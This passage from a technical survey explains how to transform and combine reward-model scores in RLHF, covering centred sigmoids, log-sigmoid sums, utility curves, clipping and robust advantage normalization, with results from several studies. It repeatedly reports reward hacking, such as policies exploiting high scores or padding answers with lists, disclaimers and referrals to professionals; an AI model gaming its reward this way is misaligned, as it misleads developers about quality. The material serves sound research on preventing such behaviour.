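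These results are for the last checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

Min-max scaling's win rate is within four points of PAR's, although the scaling is linear at any given point in training. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. The table is much stronger evidence for a fixed output range than for the sigmoid's shape. Clipping also bounds the reward, but its limits move with the running mean. A second pass through the data separated the leading methods more clearly, as the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined while PAR's stayed high.

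A stronger effective KL penalty could explain part of the result. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so one raw point adds at most 0.25 to the PAR reward. With the same KL coefficient, the penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the raw score. Min-max scaling divides by the range, which is at least twice the standard deviation, so it makes the penalty at least twice as strong as standardization does. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would show how much of the benefit remains.

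### Which features of the curve helped

Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the reward, min(r, 5.0), had a similar effect over two passes through the data. The ceiling result is the most direct evidence that very high scores cause the damage, because the ceiling leaves every score below 5.0 unchanged.

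The centred versions of sigmoid and tanh consistently reached higher win rates than the uncentred σ(r) and tanh(r). Centring with one reference response per prompt worked about as well as with ten, and much better than no centring. The exact centre therefore seems to matter less than keeping the initial scores away from the flat parts of the curve.

A deliberately misplaced curve, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the centred score, is steepest at x = 3. At x = 0 its slope is about 0.0004, nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The win rate of the policy trained with this curve rose slowly at first, and reward hacking appeared later in training, after the policy had reached the steep part of the curve.

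The sigmoid's shape also doesn't depend on where this reward model stops being reliable. The predicted preference probability tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.4. At that point the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, and the policy can gain up to another 0.2 of reward in the unreliable region, so PAR reduces the incentive to go there but doesn't remove it.

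### A smaller effect without a critic

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the unshaped reward on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, again with a single reward. They used four base models and several training algorithms, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

With PPO, the unshaped reward led to hacking in three of the four models. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1 8B's also collapsed, but both stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Results for the Gemma models were similar with A2C, an older algorithm that also uses a critic. Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 0.40 with the unshaped reward and stayed near 0.74 with PAR.

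The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. With both the unshaped reward and PAR, training was stable for Gemma2-2B and led to mild hacking late in training for Gemma2-9B. For Llama, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped reward and ended near 0.62 with PAR. For Qwen, the final win rate was slightly higher with the unshaped reward (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

This pattern fits the argument about the critic. GRPO's standardization also removes the overall scale, so with one reward a sigmoid can change only the relative gaps between responses. With several components, it also changes how much each one contributes to the sum, but none of these runs had more than one component.

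### Bounding each error separately

Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from summed components in *Internalizing Geometric Law*, where they trained a model to read a description of a figure and write a program that outputs its exact coordinates. A hard problem has about 16 constraints, such as a line touching a circle or two sides being perpendicular. A solver measures the size of each violation, called the residual.

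The obvious reward pools all residuals before applying a bounded curve:

R_pooled = exp(−(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_C²)/10)

Their saturating additive reward applies a curve to each residual first and then averages the results over the C constraints:

R_additive = (1/C) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/0.1)

The exponential is steepest at zero error and flattens as the error grows. Sigmoids would also fit the definition, which only requires a decreasing curve between 0 and 1 for each constraint.

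Suppose one solution satisfies 15 of 16 constraints and misses the last by 8. A second satisfies only four, missing one by 8 and the other eleven by 0.5. Their pooled rewards are 0.0017 and 0.0013, while their additive rewards are 0.94 and 0.25. If a third solution in the group is perfect, GRPO gives the first two almost the same advantage under the pooled reward. Because both contain a large error, the first gets almost no credit for satisfying eleven more constraints. This problem depends on which responses GRPO compares, since standardization would magnify the small gap between the two if no response in the group had a large reward.

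Such cases were common. Among 3,893 partly correct solutions, 60% had a pooled reward below 0.1 and only 19% fell between 0.1 and 0.9. With the additive reward, 97% of these solutions fell in that middle range.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 10,000 medium-difficulty problems. In some runs they added a bonus for satisfying every constraint and a penalty for degenerate figures, such as those with all points in the same place. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The outside set contains 86 problems adapted from a school geometry benchmark.

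| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55 | 37 | 18 | 57 |
| Additive only | 46 | 41 | 9 | 62 |
| Pooled only | 47 | 41 | 10 | 55 |
| Success or failure only | 63 | 51 | 35 | 59 |
| Additive, with bonus and penalty | 62 | 50 | 41 | 66 |
| Pooled, with bonus and penalty | 59 | 47 | 18 | 60 |

When both runs included the bonus and penalty, the one that bounded each constraint separately solved 41% of hard problems, and the pooled version solved 18%. The plain success reward solved 35%. Each tier has 100 problems, so the gap between 41% and 18% is well beyond sampling error, but the gap between 41% and 35% is not. Cabral and colleagues also trained only one run per reward.

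Bounding every error limits the penalty for a serious one. A solution that satisfies 15 of 16 constraints is wrong but still gets 5.6 of the 6 points available for the additive part. Training on the additive reward alone gave worse results on hard problems than no training. The success bonus adds 4 points only when the solution satisfies every constraint. Safety can need the same treatment, since other components can outweigh even the worst failure on a bounded safety score if their combined range is large enough.

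The curve also discards the size of large errors. A residual of 1 contributes 0.00005 and a residual of 10 contributes practically zero, so the policy gets almost no credit for reducing an error from 10 to 1. In effect, the reward counts the constraints that are nearly satisfied. The curve works here because many components share the same kind of error and have equal weight, which is an easier case than balancing helpfulness against safety.

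### A case where tanh did worse

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, found that a bounded curve performed poorly in a sum. They trained small Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. One component rewards a correct guess. Another, the belief reward, measures how much each answer raises the probability b that the model itself gives to the secret word:

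Δₜ = ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁

Raw values of Δ ranged from about −22 to 24, while the reward for a correct guess had a scale of 2. The researchers multiplied the belief reward by a weight λ before adding it. Training worked best at λ = 0.1 and collapsed at λ = 0.5 or more. The largest raw value contributes 2.4 at λ = 0.1 and 12 at λ = 0.5.

They compared several ways to prepare Δ for the sum. Training went noticeably worse with raw values, tanh or a normalization based on a delayed copy of the policy than with max(Δ, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Min-max scaling of the positive values did only slightly worse than max(Δ, 0).

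Auzina and colleagues attribute the poor result of tanh to excessive compression. With a steepness of 1, a question that makes the secret word 20 times as probable has Δ = 3 and gets 0.995, while one that makes it 400 times as probable has Δ = 6 and gets 0.99999. The transform gives both questions almost the same value, though the second is far more informative. A gentler curve, tanh(Δ/10), would give 0.29 and 0.54.

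The ablation doesn't prove that compression was the cause, because tanh also kept the negative values. The two best methods removed them, and that may have mattered more than the shape of the curve. A run with tanh applied only to positive values would separate the two explanations.

Still, the best method put no ceiling on its reward, contrary to the advice that rewards should be bounded. The belief reward may need a ceiling less than a learned score does. A probability can't exceed 1, so no answer can earn more than −ln bₜ₋₁, and the secret word gives the measurement a correct target. A helpfulness model's score has no such built-in limit and no correct target.

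### When a threshold is the best reward

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which bounded reward would be best if the developer could choose any function. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds optimally. The developer is the leader and chooses a reward r between 0 and B. The follower is the policy, which becomes optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. The developer wants the highest average utility u, the true value of a response to the user.

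The best reward is a threshold. Every response with a utility above some level m gets B, and every response below m gets 0. The reason is visible in the effect of a small increase in one response's reward:

∂E[u]/∂r(y) = π(y) · (u(y) − E[u]) / β

A higher reward for y raises the average utility exactly when y is better than the current average. The developer should therefore give every above-average response the maximum reward and every below-average one the minimum. At the optimum, m equals the average utility under the resulting policy.

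In one example, the reference policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user assigns them utilities of 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1 and these utilities as the reward, the neutral answer's share rises to only 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%. Dividing β by three would have the same effect as changing the rewards, because there are only two responses. The threshold shape is a separate choice from β only when there are more than two.

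In practice a hard threshold is fragile, since a tiny change in a score near m can flip the reward from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid:

r(y) = B · σ(α(u(y) − m))

As the steepness α grows, the average utility approaches that of the threshold reward. As α goes to zero, every response gets a reward of B/2 and the policy stays at the reference. The hard threshold is therefore better in theory, and the sigmoid is used to allow for noise and estimation error. The experiments support using a sigmoid when B is large, since performance first improved with α and then declined.

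The result assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum for the reward, that the developer knows the true utility, and that the cap B is the only limit on drift from the reference policy. If the developer instead penalizes KL divergence with the same coefficient β, the best reward is the utility itself.

The experiments used the shaped reward to steer a fixed model's choice of tokens, without training a policy. The table shows average reward-model scores for Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit under two steering methods. ARGS scores candidate tokens directly, and controlled decoding uses a network that predicts the final reward. All runs used a single reward.

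| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Raw score with a cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred at the sample mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred at m | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The choice of centre made a clear difference, at least as measured by the reward model that guided the steering. In separate comparisons across all settings, GPT-4 rated the new method's responses at least as good as those from raw-score steering 66.8% of the time. That figure counts ties in the new method's favour, so two equally good methods would score above 50%.

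The assumption of a known utility fails for the shared batch. Suppose the reference policy produces the eight responses equally often, B and β are both 1, and the developer treats the helpfulness score as the true utility. H alone raises the optimal threshold to 3.03, so H gets the full reward and the other seven get nothing. In the smooth version with α = 1, H has the highest total after raw safety is added, at 1.10 compared with 1.02 for C. Centring the curve on the median avoids this problem, because the median doesn't depend on how far H's score is from the others.

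The theorem also doesn't justify a separate threshold for each component. If the user's utility is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, the optimal reward applies one threshold to that sum. A separate sigmoid on each component solves the problem of unreliable or incomparable raw scores, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

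## Log-sigmoid and utility curves that keep low scores visible

A sigmoid flattens low scores as much as high ones, so it hides the difference between a bad response and a terrible one. One-sided transforms flatten only the high end. The best-known example is the log-sigmoid, the natural logarithm of the sigmoid:

ln σ(x) = −ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), with slope 1 − σ(x)

In the log-sigmoid log σ(x), x is the raw score minus a reference level. The curve approaches 0 for high scores and the line y = x for low ones.

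| x | Sigmoid | Its slope | Log-sigmoid | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | −10.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Suppose one response scores 3 and −3 on two components, and another scores 0 on both. Their plain sums are equal, and so are the sums of their sigmoids, because the sigmoid is symmetric. The log-sigmoid sums are −3.10 and −1.39, so the balanced response scores higher.

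### Why the sum of logarithms means "all of these must hold"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. Let p(y) be the probability that response y is good. The derivation has three steps:

1. The target policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β). With β = 1, this is the distribution that remains if we sample from the reference policy and keep only good responses.
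2. The optimal policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β), where u is the reward. The two policies match if u(y) = ln p(y).
3. A response counts as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward is ln σ(r − r_ref).

With several components, the goal is a response that is good in every respect. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

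u = Σₖ ln σ(rₖ − r_ref,k) = ln Pr(good in all respects)

In the example above, the lopsided response has a 4.5% chance of being good in both respects, compared with 25% for the balanced one.

The log-sigmoid also reduces the incentive to improve a response that is already good. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. If the probabilities are instead 0.1% and 1%, both rewards multiply the odds by about 10.

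For the eight responses, we can centre helpfulness on its median of 0.8. If we treat the safety score as the probability that a response is safe, we can take its logarithm directly.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Probability of being good in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.04 | −0.11 | −1.14 | 32% |
| B | −0.91 | −0.22 | −1.14 | 32% |
| C | −0.85 | −0.05 | −0.91 | 40% |
| D | −0.74 | −0.36 | −1.10 | 33% |
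| E | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.81 | 45% |
| F | −0.60 | −0.51 | −1.11 | 33% |
| G | −0.47 | −0.29 | −0.76 | 47% |
| H | 0.00 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 10% |

H ranks last by a wide margin, with a GRPO advantage of −2.51. Helpfulness can contribute at most 0, so H's total could not exceed −2.30 even if its helpfulness score were wrong.

### Choosing the level that counts as good

The reference level determines where the curve bends. If it is too low, nearly every response lies on the flat part and the component stops influencing the update. A reference that is too high makes the curve almost a straight line, so the transform has almost no effect. With a helpfulness reference of 5, H returns to first place at −2.32, ahead of G at −4.01.

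Wang and colleagues recommend a reference level that represents a good response, is within the policy's reach, and falls where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained one small predictor for the mean score and another for the standard deviation, and assumed a normal distribution. For harmlessness alone, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that".

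When the researchers combined the two components, they lowered the reference levels. They used the median for both with best-of-k sampling, and the 75th percentile for helpfulness with PPO. The reference level acts as a weight, because a component with a lower level saturates sooner and the other then drives more of the update. An explicit weight is also possible, although the researchers see no clear interpretation for it. A weight of 2 squares the component's probability, which could be read as requiring two independent judges to approve the response.

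In the helpfulness experiment, using a reference level of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw score. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all scores for a given prompt by the same amount.

### The first experiments, and later ones

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain 44,000 and 42,000 human comparisons of assistant replies. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each component and used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy.

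The first runs optimized a single reward with PPO, so they did not test balance between components. At every level of KL divergence, policies trained on the log-sigmoid had higher win rates than those trained on the raw score. At matched KL, they also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They were less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly.

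The researchers then combined the two components and optimized the combined reward in two ways. In best-of-k sampling, they generated up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward, without any training. They also trained the policy with PPO. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

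The log-sigmoid sum won more often under both procedures. Its responses usually had similar scores on the two components, while the raw sum often produced a very high score on one and a low score on the other. The advantage appeared even in best-of-k sampling and at low KL divergence. There is little reward hacking in those settings, so Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there to the "all must hold" effect. At high KL divergence, the gap widened as the raw-sum policies deteriorated.

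This is direct evidence about balance, but the measure of success closely resembles the objective. A response must beat the median on both components to count as a success, which favours a reward designed to produce such responses. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

Later comparisons are more mixed. In Fu and colleagues' single-reward comparison, the log-sigmoid performed far worse than their centred sigmoid. This may be partly because both runs used the same KL coefficient, which restrains a policy less when the reward's slope is steeper.

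In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to edit drug-like molecules so that some properties improve by a set margin while others stay within a band. Each property to be improved is scored by a sigmoid centred on its target, with a steepness inversely proportional to the required margin. Each property to be preserved is scored by the product of two sigmoids, which is high only inside the band. The reward is the geometric mean of these scores, which equals the exponential of their average logarithm. It therefore ranks responses in the same order as the sum of those logarithms, but can't fall below 0.

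The table shows their results with GRPO and a Mistral model on five tasks, each with three or four properties and 500 test molecules. Success means improving the targeted properties while maintaining the others. Strict success also requires keeping the molecule's core structure.

| Reward | Success (%) | Strict success (%) | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7 | 14.4 | 0.58 |
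| Arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 17.1 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean with sigmoids | 48.9 | 25.1 | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than no training, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the policy optimizing easy properties to the detriment of others. They did not test an arithmetic mean of sigmoids, so the results don't show how much the geometric mean adds once the properties have a common scale.

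### A curve from economics

Economists face a similar design problem when they describe how much a person values additional amounts of a good. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions on a utility function u(x), which they explain with bread:

- More bread always gives more utility: u′(x) > 0.
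- Each extra piece adds less than the one before: u″(x) < 0.
- With unlimited bread, another piece adds nothing: u′(x) → 0 as x → ∞.
- With no bread, the first crumb is enormously valuable: u′(x) → ∞ as x → 0.

A standard function with these properties is constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C if γ = 1

A larger γ (unrelated to PPO's discount factor) makes the curve flatten sooner. The researchers shift this function to a threshold τ and replace the part below the threshold with a straight line:

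f(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

The penalty factor b, which the paper calls β, sets the slope for low scores. With γ = 0, b = 1 and τ = 0, the function returns the raw score.

Despite its name, the Inada Reward Transformation doesn't satisfy the fourth condition, because the slope below the threshold stays at b instead of becoming infinite. When γ = 1, the transform is logarithmic above the threshold, so it also has no upper limit. With γ = 1 and b = 2 for both components of the shared batch, and thresholds of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, H gets 2.22 − 0.80 = 1.42 and still comes first, ahead of G at 0.63. With γ = 2, no helpfulness score can contribute more than 1, and H falls to fourth.

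The experiments trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same Anthropic data, using the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE with a learned value function. The reward was the transformed harmlessness score plus the raw helpfulness score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used validation data to select γ = 1, b = 2 and τ = 0 from 24 parameter combinations.

A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model then compared the responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. The preference rates below count a tie as half a win, so 0.50 means no difference. The last row comes from a second set of runs that transformed helpfulness instead.

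| Transformed component | γ | b | τ | Preference on harmlessness | Preference on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (selected) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Excluding ties, the selected model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The plain-sum policy had learned to pad its answers with disclaimers and smiley faces. For example, it ended one reply about food and culture with a warning that it was not a doctor. The selected model avoided this in the examples shown.

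The last two rows cast doubt on the cause of the improvement. With γ = 0 and b = 1, the formula reduces to r − τ, so these runs only added 1 to every harmlessness score or 3 to every helpfulness score. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, yet adding 3 to helpfulness produced nearly the same preference rates as the selected model and the same win rates of 75% and 52%. Either random variation between training runs or the time the value function needs to learn the new reward level could explain this. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 don't include variation between runs.

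The effect of b is also erratic. A stronger penalty on low harmlessness scores should make the policy more harmless, but raising b from 2 to 3 with γ = 0 lowered the preference rate from 0.57 to 0.33. Each setting would need repeated runs to separate the effect of the curve from chance.

### Correlated components

The product rule requires that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one component doesn't depend on the judgement on another. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across different responses. The rule fails when two components measure much the same thing.

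Suppose two nearly identical safety models each give a response a 10% chance of being good, and the response is almost certainly helpful. Its true chance of passing both safety checks is close to 10%, but the product of the two probabilities is 1%. Another response might have a 10% chance of being helpful and pass both safety checks almost certainly. The log-sum gives this second response −2.3 and the first −4.6, although both are about equally likely to be good in all respects. A plain sum also counts duplicates twice, but the log-sigmoid is steep at low scores, which makes the extra penalty for failure large. Averaging the logarithms of the near-duplicates before adding the rest removes most of the problem.

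Reward components can duplicate each other by accident. In its experiments, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) sets every secondary reward to zero unless the answer earns some accuracy reward. The format reward is then 1 exactly when the accuracy reward is positive, so it no longer measures format separately. The method is meant to account for correlations when it adds the components' advantages.

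### Components with noisy low scores

A log-sigmoid passes on errors in low scores almost in full. At x = −3 its slope is 0.95, compared with 0.045 for a sigmoid, so the same small error has 21 times the effect. This sensitivity is useful if low scores reliably identify serious failures, but harmful if they mostly reflect unusual phrasing or topics the reward model never saw in training. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Maura-Rivero and colleagues varied the amount of noise in the low scores.

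Noise also lowers the average reward, because the curve bends downwards. If a response's true score is x = 0 but the reward model's error is +3 or −3 with equal probability, its average log-sigmoid is −1.55 instead of −0.69. The policy can therefore gain by avoiding responses that the reward model scores inconsistently, even if they are good on average. This risk aversion may be desirable in a safety component, but it could favour bland answers in a helpfulness component.

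Whether to flatten high scores also depends on where the reward model is accurate. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from theory that errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most harm to the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, which supports flattening high scores when they are unreliable. But the paper also concludes that a reward model can guide training effectively if it distinguishes well among excellent responses, and a log-sigmoid removes most of the difference between their scores. Its outputs at x = 3 and x = 5 differ by only 0.04.

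### A lower side without a floor

The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound, so a single very low score can dominate an update. If H's safety score in the shared batch fell from 0.1 to 0.001, its logarithm would fall from −2.3 to −6.9. H's advantage would hardly change, because it is already near the limit of −√7, but the range of the other seven advantages would shrink from 0.84 to 0.19. At a safety score of 0.000001, that range would be 0.09. Safety classifier outputs of 0.001 and 0.000001 may both mean "almost certainly unsafe", yet lowering H's score from the first to the second roughly halves the range of the other advantages. In PPO, a very low reward can cause a similarly large error in the critic.

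This damage affects the estimate of the update, not its goal. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward of minus infinity removes that response and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, whereas a reward of plus infinity would give that response all the probability. Best-of-k sampling is similarly safe, since it doesn't select a response with a very low score. An unbounded lower side is therefore less dangerous than an unbounded upper side, but GRPO and PPO still need a lower limit.

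One solution is to replace p with ε + (1 − ε)p before taking the logarithm, where ε is a small probability that the judgement is wrong. With ε = 0.01, no component can contribute less than −4.6. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) uses a harder limit for training objectives based on log-likelihoods, which can fall to minus infinity. It rescales each objective linearly and sets everything below a chosen level to 0.

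Any such floor flattens the curve somewhere, because a curve that stayed steep as scores fell would have no lower limit. The geometric mean of Gao and colleagues also flattens at low scores. If one score is 3 and the other drops from −8 to −10, the geometric mean falls only from 0.018 to 0.007, while the sum of log-sigmoids falls by 2.

Quantiles avoid this conflict because their lowest value is already 0. In Balashankar and colleagues' worst-of-4 simulations, the logarithm of the quantile, which has no floor, gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the plain quantile. The bounded function −e^(−10q) did even better. Its slope is about 8,100 times as steep at the 10th percentile as at the top, compared with only 10 times for the logarithm. These simulations used a single reward, but they show that a curve can protect against the worst responses without an unlimited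 penalty.

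## Clipping, and what a bound does against heavy-tailed errors

Clipping gives a score a floor, a ceiling or both, and leaves everything in between unchanged. With a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the clipped score is

clip(r) = min(u, max(l, r))

Clipping has a slope of 1 between its limits and 0 outside them. A helpfulness gap of 0.2 between the limits is still 0.2 after clipping, so a weight has the same effect there as it would without clipping, whereas a sigmoid compresses gaps everywhere. Scores beyond the same limit become equal.

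Methods differ mainly in where the limits come from:

- Fixed clipping uses limits that the developer sets once for the whole of training.
- A running window puts the limits one standard deviation below and above the running mean of the component's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, it clips 32% of them.
- Winsorizing puts the limits at percentiles of the sample, such as the 10th and 90th.
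- Quantizing goes further and replaces every score with one of a few levels, so the output is flat except where it jumps from one level to the next.

The helpfulness scores of the eight responses show how the last three work. Their mean is 1.75 and their standard deviation is 2.76, so a window computed from this group alone has an upper limit of 4.51. H's clipped total is 4.61, more than twice G's. H raises its own limit because its score enters both the mean and the standard deviation. If H's helpfulness score were 90, the limit would be about 41. A single score has less effect on a window averaged over many batches.

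The result of winsorizing depends on how the software computes percentiles. With linear interpolation between 1.3 and 9.0, the 90th percentile of the eight scores is 3.61, so H still comes first. Replacing the highest score with the second highest is safer and lowers H's helpfulness to 1.3. But if a second response exploited the same loophole and scored 8.0, this would lower H's score only to 8.0.

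Suppose we quantize helpfulness by scoring it 0 below 0.5, 0.5 from 0.5 to just under 1.0, and 1 from 1.0 upwards. Adding this to raw safety puts G first with 1.75 and H sixth with 1.10. However, F now gets half a point more than E for helpfulness, although its raw score is only 0.1 higher, so a small reward model error near a threshold can change a response's total considerably.

### How much depends on the ceiling

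With fixed clipping, everything depends on the choice of limit. The table applies different ceilings to helpfulness and then adds raw safety.

| Helpfulness ceiling | H's total | G's total | H's place | H's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10 | 2.05 | First | +2.63 |
| 2.0 | 2.10 | 2.05 | First | +1.51 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.05 | Tied for third | +0.29 |
| 1.3 | 1.40 | 2.05 | Tied for fifth | −0.33 |
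| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.75 | Tied for last | −1.27 |

A ceiling of 2.0 cuts H's helpfulness score from 9 to 2, but H still ranks first. H's advantage turns negative only when the ceiling falls below about 1.41. A ceiling of 1.0 puts H last, but it also gives F and G the same helpfulness score, and G loses its lead over E. Only ceilings between 1.3 and 1.4 make H less likely without changing any other helpfulness score.

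That range would differ in another group. If H's safety score were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a ceiling of 1.3 would leave H in second place. Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed zero point, so the same ceiling might clip every response to one prompt and none to another, unless the developer first subtracts the score of a reference response.

### Atari games and the frequency of reward

Clipping became widespread in reinforcement learning through video games. In 2015, the DQN program learned to play a variety of Atari games using the same training settings for all of them. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the difficulty this posed. Rewards in Pong lie between −1 and +1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. DQN trains a network to predict future reward, and doubling the numbers it must predict quadruples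 the updates to the network's lower layers. A step size that suits Pong can therefore be far too large for Ms. Pac-Man.

DQN clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. This made the games comparable but changed the goal. In most of them, rewards are rare and lie outside that range, so the program learned to score often instead of scoring highly. In a bowling game that rewards each throw by the number of pins it knocks down, one pin would count as much as nine. In a skiing game that penalizes all missed gates at once at the finish, missing one gate would bring the same penalty as missing ten. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) adds that clipping can make the best possible play unattainable.

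The reply from van Hasselt and colleagues was Pop-Art, which rescales the numbers the network has to predict and leaves the rewards alone. For each new target Y, it updates a running mean μ, a running mean of squares ν and a standard deviation σ:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY,  ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²,  σ² = ν − μ²

The network then learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ. Changing μ and σ would also change all the network's existing predictions in raw points, so the method adjusts the last layer's weights at the same time to cancel this effect. The researchers report that Pop-Art could replace clipping without lowering overall performance.

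No normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value, whatever the rewards. This limit is about 100 at β = 0.0001. At β = 1/G it is √(G − 1), the highest possible z-score in a group of G. As with z-scores, a huge target also shrinks the differences between ordinary targets after normalization.

Schaul and colleagues trained one network with ten outputs, five on clipped rewards and five on raw ones. A separate rule chose which output controlled each game, based on the score that output was likely to reach.

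Scaling the critic's targets helps it learn but doesn't balance a sum of reward components, because the policy is still trained to maximize the raw total. Clipping changes the balance, but as in Atari, it removes differences between rewards beyond the bound. If a developer clips the number of passed tests at 1, a program that passes one test earns as much as one that passes ten.

### How far one score can move the update

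Statisticians compare methods like these by influence, which is how much the result changes when a single observation changes. For a group of responses, we can raise one score without limit and see how the advantages change.

| Method | Advantage of the altered response | Differences among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | Approaches √(G − 1) | Vanish |
| Robust centre, root-mean-square distance from it | Approaches √G | Vanish |
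| Median, median distance from it | Grows without limit | Remain |
| Fixed ceiling, then mean and standard deviation | Stops changing at the ceiling | Remain |
| Ranks | Stops changing in first place | Remain |

Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 groups of 16 answers to mathematics problems, written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and scored by a learned reward model. In each group they shifted one score up or down by up to 16 standard deviations, computed over all the scores, and recalculated the advantages without training a policy. The test used a single reward, so it does not directly measure the balance between components.

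Their own method first estimates a robust centre θ, which a few extreme scores can hardly move. It then passes each score's distance from the centre, u = r − θ, through a bounded curve:

χ(u) = u/√(1 + (u/κ)²)

The curve has a slope of 1 near zero, and its output never exceeds κ in absolute value. The advantage is χ(u) divided by its root-mean-square value in the group. The table shows the results for the largest shift. "Contrast kept" is the size of the differences among the 15 unaltered responses after the change, relative to their size before it.

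| Method | Growth of the divisor | Contrast kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
| Robust centre only | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust centre and bounded distance | 1.9 times | 52.0% |

The robust centre moved by only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.00 for the mean. But the altered score still inflated the divisor, so the unaltered responses became almost indistinguishable. Bounding the distances prevented most of this. With a quarter of the shift, the bounded version kept 52.9% of the contrast, almost the same as with the full shift, because the curve had already saturated at the smaller shift.

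The shifts ranged from 3.5 to about 113 times the typical standard deviation within a group, which was 0.165. The bounded version lost nearly half the contrast because, with κ = 1, the altered response could still lie six times as far from the centre as a typical response. A smaller κ would probably keep more contrast after such an error, but it would also compress ordinary differences.

The result also depends on κ in the shared batch. If we centre helpfulness on 0.8, apply the curve and add raw safety, H comes second with κ = 1, but its total falls below the average with κ = 0.5.

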